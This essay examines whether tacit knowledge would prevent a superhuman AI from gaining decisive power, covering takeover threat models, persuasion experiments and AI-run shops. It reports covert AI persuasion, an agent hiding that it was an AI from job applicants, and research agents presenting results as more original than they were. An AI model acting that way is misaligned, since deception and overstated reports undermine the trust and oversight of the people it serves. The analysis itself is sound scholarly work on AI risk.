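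Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a less controlled test. Its agents post, comment and vote, and more than two million had registered by early 2026. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents shifted toward the kind of post that had earned them votes no more than if the votes had been shuffled at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. When the researchers asked who the influential members were, the agents reached no consensus and often made up their answers.

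Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both studies could be right about norms, because an agent might follow a forum's rules while its posts as a whole changed very little. Their findings on rewards are harder to reconcile. Some apparent customs may come from the people who run the agents, since *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study that found coordinated networks of bots on the site.

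### Technologies that shape a culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans say they think it is a mistake to see large models as agents at all, which would also rule them out as members of a society. They compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of farmers and bakers know, but it is not an agent. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the chatbot's answers. People treat chatbots as agents because chatbots talk, much as they treat characters in a folk tale as agents.

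Farrell and colleagues contrast these technologies with people, who observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. They argue that imitation would be pointless if nobody came up with anything new. They accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, but in March 2025 they thought such systems were very far from human abilities.

Collins partly agrees, writing that a language model is born "into a body of text" rather than into a society. He still fears that models will socialise us by eroding the groups in which people learn who they are. He finds this more frightening than slavery to machines, because slaves know they are enslaved. Farrell and colleagues have a related concern that models may make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data.

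Neither concern requires machines to be members. A technology can change a group's standards without having the kind of say that members have. The printing press, for example, helped to settle English spelling without being an English speaker.

The comparison with print fits a chatbot that answers a single question better than it fits an agent that keeps notes, checks its results and revises its methods, or a model that proves a theorem by a completely new construction. The agent and the model do some of what Farrell and colleagues reserved for people and other animals. But their abilities don't give them a say in a society's practices. If a teenager uses a word in a new way, her friends may copy her or tease her, and in either case they treat the usage as hers. If a chatbot does it, users are more likely to report a fault, and the company may retrain the model. People in an office may be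 less strict, and could all adopt an agent's way of naming files because nobody wants to rename them.

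## The argument that tacit knowledge limits AI power

A power argument is about whether an AI of superhuman intelligence could gain decisive power over people. That is much more than the influence of an AI agent that gets an office to adopt its file names, which the people there could stop using tomorrow. People who think an AI could gain decisive power often compare humans with other species. The LessWrong post *A Response to the Richards et al* uses the example of rhinos, which are far stronger than people. Humans have driven them to the brink of extinction without any particular malice, because humans could make tools, track the animals and build vehicles. If intelligence gave humans that advantage, a much more intelligent machine might have a similar advantage over humans.

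One reply is that people get things done using knowledge that no mind could work out for itself, however clever it was. The reply has three premises:

1. An AI could gain decisive power only by acting effectively in the world.
2. Acting effectively requires tacit knowledge.
3. Nobody can acquire tacit knowledge just by thinking or reading.

It follows that intelligence alone would not give an AI decisive power.

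The third premise can look true by definition. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, a 2019 talk by an economist at MIT, quotes a dictionary definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge people get not "from being taught, or from books, etc., but from personal experience". On that definition nobody could deny the third premise, but the second would be much harder to support. Anyone defending the second premise would have to show that each thing an AI needed to do could be learned only from experience. It wouldn't be enough to show that nobody had written the knowledge down, since somebody still might.

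### Sceptics about intelligence and power

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) comes close to this argument without using the word "tacit". Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he inherits what other people discovered, and because banks and the internet help him deal with millions of strangers. Grace reckons that human-level intelligence without such an inheritance gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

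She also doubts that a machine somewhat smarter than a person could match a whole society's research. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It still took several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence.

Some of what Bob inherits may not be on the internet. People copy each other's habits and customs, learn from each other in person, and use objects that have other people's knowledge built into them. A factory's owner, for instance, benefits from its designers' thinking even if nobody wrote it down. Grace raises this as a possible gap in what an AI could learn, but she expects AI systems to fill it if people give them the same opportunities as humans. Her best guess is that they would be better than humans at gathering information and coordinating, so she mostly doubts the third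 premise. She seems more confident that an AI's power would depend on what society allowed it to do, because a person's power depends on having a job, legal rights and people who listen.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also emphasise obstacles outside the machine. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. One of their examples of slow institutions is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. The delay is not due to a lack of any kind of knowledge, so their argument would hold even if machines acquired all the tacit knowledge people have. But "should be" makes the argument partly a recommendation, which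 people could ignore.

Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, comes closer to the third premise. He argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, and he points out that self-driving cars took decades. This is an argument about speed, since the cars did eventually learn to drive. A better design might reduce the practice a machine needs but couldn't eliminate it.

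In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people confuse the two. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he points out, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists ought to be running the world. Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the usual commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink humanity.

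Patel's argument also does not need the third premise. An AI might know exactly how a president behaves and still have none of a president's authority, because people have chosen somebody else for the office. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a successful politician's skills and drives. He denies only that training AI for tasks such as writing code is likely to produce them.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) depends more on collective knowledge. They criticise the idea that AI agents could replace a bureaucracy and simply carry out a leader's orders. Officials at every level have to reconcile aims that cannot be compared on a common scale. In the 1930s, for example, the officials running the American government's job-creation programme had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Farrell and Shalizi think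 officials manage such conflicts by continually adjusting to one another, which standard AI methods do not do well. They add that statistical models perform better in common situations by performing worse in rare ones, and may give no sign that a situation is rare.

This is a good objection to a machine that maximises a single number, but it is less convincing against AI agents in general, because several agents could also bargain and revise their aims. They would still have to work out what the people affected would accept. The officials couldn't calculate that either, but colleagues and angry citizens told them when they had got it wrong.

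### Replies from people who expect AI to be powerful

In a reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argues that a group of people needs different members for planning, persuasion and physical work, while one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Thousands of nearly identical copies of that AI could then work together towards the same goal. The writer Holden Karnofsky made the related argument in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than humans could still defeat humanity, because whoever trained the first one would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

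Copies would largely answer Grace's point about the Manhattan Project. She had already accepted that many AI systems together might achieve what one could not, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* suggests that each copy could start with a good deal of social knowledge. But copies don't add knowledge that the original lacked. If one copy doesn't know how much grease a sapphire crystal needs, a million copies won't know either until some of them can experiment with one.

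Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thinks people underestimate how much a powerful mind could learn from very little evidence. He wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. This directly challenges the third premise. It has some force for physics, where the same laws apply to apples and planets, but much less for facts that could easily have been otherwise. Three frames of an apple contain no evidence about whether people in a nearby village greet each other with a handshake or a kiss, and a perfect reasoner would recognize that.

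Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, answered that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to have brought human abilities close to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools and training, including AI tools, and so improves as AI does. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, repeats some of Alexander's points with newer evidence.

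Tools improve what people can do only if they have the tools and enough time to use them. Grace compares somebody who can multiply large numbers in their head with somebody who has to get out a calculator. The first has an advantage when comparing prices in a shop but hardly any when buying a house. By the same reasoning, people with good AI tools might keep up with an AI agent on a large, slow project but fall behind in a fast-moving conflict. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, which examines her objections one by one, still finds it likely that superhuman AI could overpower humanity.

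### How the third premise changes meaning

Suppose an AI had to run a ferry to a small island. The mooring crew know that a bollard at the north berth is loose, but nobody has logged it. The captain can bring the boat alongside in a crosswind. The woman in the ticket office has a good idea which cancellations the islanders will forgive, and she would never cancel the early boat on the day of a funeral. All of them have tacit knowledge, but the AI would have to make up for each person's absence in a different way.

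Knowing that the bollard is loose is relational knowledge. The AI could get it by asking the crew or looking through a camera on the quay. If "reading" includes reading an answer to a question, the third premise is false here. If nobody had noticed the loose bollard yet, the AI could discover it only by inspecting or testing the moorings. Thinking and reading would then not be enough, but the obstacle would disappear once the AI could experiment.

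The captain's skill is somatic. An AI with no body and no helpers could read every manual on ship handling and still be unable to dock a boat. The third premise is true of such an AI, but few people would build one to run a ferry. If the AI could control the rudder and engines, it could practise in a simulator and then on the water. It could also employ the captain. It would need people who already had the skill, because the novices in the laboratory trials often failed even with AI advice.

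The ticket clerk's judgement is collective knowledge, and the third premise is contested here. Collins would say that nobody can learn what the islanders will forgive without living among them. But a language model could know from reading that people mind missing funerals, and it could go through twenty years of complaints. Those complaints might not show that last winter's cancellations had left people less patient than usual. Existing evidence suggests that models learn widely shared norms well from text but are worse at judging what a small group of experts will value. The AI might improve by dealing with passengers every day, which is closer to taking part in the island's life than to reading about it.

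The sceptical argument works only if "tacit knowledge" means the same thing in its second and third premises. The second is most plausible when the term covers all three kinds, because almost every job needs some of each. The third is most plausible when the term covers only collective knowledge that has never appeared in print. Switching between these meanings can make an AI's lack of a captain's hands sound as serious as Collins' claim that machines can't be socialised. A sound version would have to show that gaining power depends on collective knowledge that an AI couldn't acquire by dealing with people.

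### Whether people could uninvent the bomb

The historical case that best supports the sceptics is nuclear weapons design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. This counters the common claim that disarmament is pointless because nobody can uninvent the bomb. If weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi think even a ban on testing could cause some of this loss.

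Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from the history of weapons programmes and from interviews with designers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the American design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, even with detailed information from a spy. Britain's attempt also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

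Decades later, American designers used very large computer programs, but they insisted that the programs didn't replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast.

Tacit knowledge probably explains only part of the delays. As MacKenzie and Spinardi say, producing the nuclear material took an enormous effort in a country devastated by war, and that effort would have been necessary even with perfect instructions. Britain was also slow, even though the scientists it had sent could carry knowledge home in their heads. The know-how was presumably spread among many more people than Britain had sent, so each visitor brought back only part of it.

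MacKenzie and Spinardi do not use Collins' division, which he published fifteen years later. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". With the words in brackets, the definition covers both omissions that somebody could correct and skills that nobody could write down. The newspaper summary illustrates tacit knowledge with cycling, a somatic skill, but most of the difficulties in the copying programmes look relational, because they concerned how materials and equipment behave, and the new teams overcame them without belonging to the original community. The designers' judgement is harder to classify. It may depend partly on standards they shared, which would make it the collective knowledge of a very small group.

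A learner that can experiment can recover lost knowledge of how materials behave, because the materials still behave the same way. Experiments can't recover lost customs in this way. If the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, no experiment will reveal her word for "cousin". So the history of the bomb is evidence that a capable group with written information can still need years of work, but not that such a group will fail, since both the Soviet and the British copying programmes succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that reinvention would remain possible, and that a country willing to take short cuts might manage it fairly quickly.

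Experiments also make it harder to work unnoticed. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. An AI that had to experiment on a large scale would likewise need equipment, supplies and people, any of which might give it away, whereas an AI that only had to think would leave much less for others to notice.

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected knowledge to disappear because the people who have it retire and die, but if a machine had acquired a skill, its owners could store its program and copy it a century later without training a new generation. That would make it harder for a society to give up any technology by letting the know-how lapse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions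 that a weapons programme needs.

### Cannot, cannot yet and cannot alone

The claim that AI can't acquire tacit knowledge may mean that no machine ever could, that present machines can't, or that a machine couldn't without people and equipment. Only the first would permanently limit AI power. It has little support in the case of relational and somatic knowledge, and even Collins does not go as far as claiming it for collective knowledge.

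If a machine can't do something yet, the important question is how long it will take before it can. Narayanan's point about learning by doing bears on this question. Faster thinking can't eliminate all the time that real-world practice takes, so people may be able to see a machine improving and respond. The delay would be shorter if the machine practised in many places at once or if the task could be simulated well.

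AI, like every powerful person, cannot do everything alone. Stalin could not have built an atomic bomb himself, but he gave the work top priority, and people with the necessary skills did it. He didn't need their knowledge because he had authority over them, and Patel and Grace make the same point about power in general. An AI without such authority would have to pay, persuade or deceive people, and they could refuse.

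People can refuse to help with a plan only if they know what it is. Most of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. They worked for wages, in wartime, for a government they already obeyed. An AI would have to give people some other reason to do work whose purpose they didn't understand.

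## Which kind of tacit knowledge each route to power needs

An AI could try to gain power by persuading people, running organisations, attacking computer systems, doing research or making physical goods. These routes need different kinds of tacit knowledge, and for some, the AI could rely on people who already have that knowledge. There is evidence about AI's abilities on each route, but nobody has seen an AI gain decisive power by any of them, so any conclusion about power is an inference.

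### Persuading people

In recent experiments, persuasion depended more on how much information the persuader supplied than on collective knowledge, which it seems to need because a remark that wins over one listener may offend another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policies. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

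A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. Most of the debaters came back and spent eight hours practising against the AI with a tool that also showed them what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that tailoring arguments to the listener added little compared with using larger models or training them further.

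Most of the AI's true claims were presumably available in print. It also needed enough collective knowledge to hold a polite conversation, but apparently not a close feel for each listener. Current models seem to know enough for one conversation with a willing stranger.

AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which involved 14,779 British adults, found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, although giving away a few pence is a very weak test of whether people will act against their own interests. The AI's effect in the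 policy conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later.

Ordinary chatbot use gives a persuader fewer opportunities. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the first shift would make a difference of about 1 percentage point and the second about 21.

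Four in ten users in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the weak effect. The researchers estimate that even users who had a persuasive conversation shifted by only about 0.07, perhaps because a passing remark contains much less information than a full discussion.

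Choosing a natural moment to mention something is a polimorphic action, and the chatbot did it fairly well. Users trusted it as much as the ordinary version, though they were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them. Its main difficulty was that users rarely gave it a chance to raise the subject. A friend can bring up politics at dinner because the others accept her as a friend, but an AI could know exactly how friends talk without being accepted as one. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were strangers too, so these experiments show little about the long-term loyalty that a bid for power would probably require.

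### Running an organisation

Running even a small shop requires a wider range of knowledge. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's lunchroom. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better records of stock and customers, and a second AI agent as chief executive, and weeks with a loss became rare.

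One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. An experienced shopkeeper does this out of habit, and writing the habit down turned relational knowledge into a procedure. The AI chief executive helped less. It reduced discounts but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

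Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, then opened businesses of its own. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop on a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. In Stockholm it put an agent called Mona in charge of a café. Both agents hired people. The table classifies some of the failures in the three businesses, along with the physical work people had to do. The classification is an inference from fairly short accounts.

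| What happened | What the agent lacked | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius was ready to agree a contract for onions that a 1958 American law forbids | Attention to a published law | Explicit |
| Luna forgot its own attendance policy and lost the staff rota | Use of its own records | Explicit |
| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | A fact about the kitchen | Relational |
| People stacked shelves, painted walls and made coffee | A body | Somatic |
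| Claudius accepted a staff member's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted, then announced that another employee was the new chief executive | A sense of who can speak for whom | Collective |
| Mona messaged a barista at night and asked him to pay for supplies | A sense of what a manager may ask | Collective |

Some of the worst failures didn't involve tacit knowledge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how a worker at a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent, arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

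What Mona didn't know about the eggs is a clear case of relational knowledge. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the staff told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

The failures involving collective tacit knowledge are harder to interpret. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, the barista at the Stockholm café said the salary was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours and forgot his holiday requests. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and an earlier Gemini model predicted everyday norms better than nearly any individual person. If asked whether managers should message staff at night, Mona would probably have said no. It may have had the knowledge but failed to use it without being prompted, like the laboratory agents that needed a one-sentence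 hint.

Luna managed a good deal by itself. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the agent's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to employees' schedules, that no human had approved first. But when a checkout tool broke, Luna had to refer the problem to its human "Board". In June 2026 two visitors tried to buy something while the agent was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised him to. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging to buy mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

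By August 2026 the shop had not made a profit. According to Daily Sabah, the café had taken more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. Companies have released better models since these trials started, and better memory alone would prevent several of the failures. But these businesses show very little about whether an AI could run an organisation that people didn't want it to run. Andon Labs employed the shop's staff, guaranteed their pay and would have stepped in over an illegal decision. Much of the agent's authority was therefore the company's.

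### Attacking computer systems

A computer responds to a command in the same way whoever sends it, so attacks on computers need little somatic or collective knowledge except where they rely on deceiving people. The knowledge an attacker lacks is mostly relational, such as how a particular organisation has set up its equipment. Owners may keep this secret, or may never have noticed a weakness. An AI could learn some of it by trial and error, although defenders may detect repeated attempts.

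An official forecast is consistent with this account. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. It expected the threat to come from attackers developing and improving methods they already used.

AI's cybersecurity abilities spread quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best openly downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Attackers and defenders can both use the open models.

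The centre was considering attacks by people, who choose to use AI and have uses for what they obtain. An AI acting alone, however, would have to turn access to a computer into lasting control over people. If it stole money, for instance, it would still need someone to accept the money in return for work. That step requires persuasion or organisation, and therefore whatever collective knowledge those depend on.

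### Doing research

Research could help an AI along every other route to power, since the AI might invent better robots or improve AI itself. Machines already succeed in mathematics, where software can check the result. Two studies from 2026 looked at AI research, where success is often harder to judge.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault. Of the 11 collaborators asked beforehand who gave an answer, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

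The papers were poor. The reviewers scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early, and reported the failures as findings.

The agents could also ask another AI agent to review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents had the explicit criticism but lacked a sense of which objections were fatal. That sense looks like the collective knowledge of a research community, which models also seemed to lack when they judged proposals in *TASTE*.

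Other failures don't fit that explanation. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit that the agents had been given in writing, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour, even though they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. A research community can't teach them this by example, because no human works at that speed, so they would probably have to learn it from their own work.

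The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leading researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the team published most of its evidence, and when it repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a more measurable task. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how slowly its own method ran. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their reports made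 the results look more original than they were, and people had to check everything.

Some newer models had probably read the published paper during training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Similarly, the British laboratories had papers about the TEA laser but couldn't build one from them. The results don't show whether the models lacked a detail that the paper left out, which would be relational knowledge, or the persistence to get a method they understood to work.

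Progress has been fast, though. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress may not depend on open-ended projects like the ones they set. An AI could also rely on people's research taste by letting them choose the questions and judge the answers. If it had aims of its own, those people would have a chance to notice what it was trying to build.

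### Making physical goods

Manufacturing needs a good deal of somatic knowledge, such as how to handle soft materials or notice that a machine feels wrong, and relational knowledge about suppliers, tools and tolerances. Robots can acquire bodily skills, but an AI that needed physical work done in 2026 usually had to hire people. In a statement quoted by Blooloop, Andon Labs said the AI agent Luna needed human workers because "General-purpose robotics isn't quite there yet". Luna found painters online, told them by phone what to do, and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture.

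The painters already knew how to paint, so the agent avoided the difficulties of advising novices. Another option is to buy a machine that makes the skill unnecessary. In Project Vend, a separate agent that made custom goods found it much easier to sell some tungsten cubes at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

A factory is much harder to run than a shop with hired painters, and thousands of factories that supply one another with parts are harder still. Much of the knowledge that keeps them running is probably unwritten, such as which supplier's steel needs checking and which press sticks on cold mornings. Each piece could be stated, measured or rediscovered, but rediscovering them by experiment would take time and materials. As with the copying of the atomic bomb, this could delay a capable group by years without stopping it.

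### Whether an AI could get round the collective barrier

Even if Collins is right that machines can't acquire collective knowledge of their own, an AI might still direct people who have it. Sanders managed LIGO by talking to specialists whose work he couldn't do, and a language model might similarly use interactional expertise to decide whom to hire and what to ask of them.

The AI-run businesses partly support this reply. Luna organised painting and shelving without being able to do either. But Mona could presumably talk about cafés in general and still knew too little about the one it was running. Collins thought that interactional expertise declines without continued contact with practitioners, and a manager that learns about its kitchen only through messages needs people who are willing to correct it. A manager also has to get people to do what it asks, and Sanders had the authority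 of his appointment to help him. An employee at Luna's shop told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

The other reply is that an AI with its own production would have less need of human conventions. Whether a loaf is good depends on the people who eat it, but a bolt that one robot makes for another only has to fit and hold. An AI that controlled its own mines, power stations and factories would have no customers or staff to please. It would mainly need somatic and relational knowledge, which machines have already begun to acquire.

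Nobody has tested anything like this. The AI would first need land, permits, suppliers and builders to get the mines and factories, so it would depend most on human acceptance at the start. A lack of collective knowledge might therefore only delay an AI that found enough people to help it through that period.

### If people stopped helping

A sceptic can answer that both replies underestimate how much repair people do. Anthropic's staff stocked Claudius's shelves but also rescued it from bad deals, and the baristas stopped Mona from heating eggs in the wrong oven. If people realised that an AI was working against them, they might stop making these repairs, and its mistakes would start to matter.

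Trade unions already use the "work-to-rule" against human managers. Employees do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more, and services often slow down badly because the rules don't cover everything employees normally do to keep services running. An AI's human staff could do the same without sabotaging anything.

Velez and colleagues found a little evidence that people withdraw from a machine when they sense its aims. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were less willing to go on using it or to recommend it to a friend. But the difference was only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and these users sent about as many messages as others during the study, perhaps because they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Wages would also give an AI's employees a reason to stay, especially if they had doubts about its aims but no proof.

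People may not find out those aims in time. Luna sometimes told job applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, and it said that telling them would "likely deter good applicants". The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. People also repair a machine's output without noticing, which makes it hard for them to stop.

Refusal would also have to be widespread, because the agent could replace a single barista who stopped correcting orders. Machines also need less repair as they improve. Anthropic's shop, for example, became more profitable with a few procedures and better tools. The need for human help therefore seems to limit present systems, but how long it lasts will depend on how quickly machines learn to do without it.
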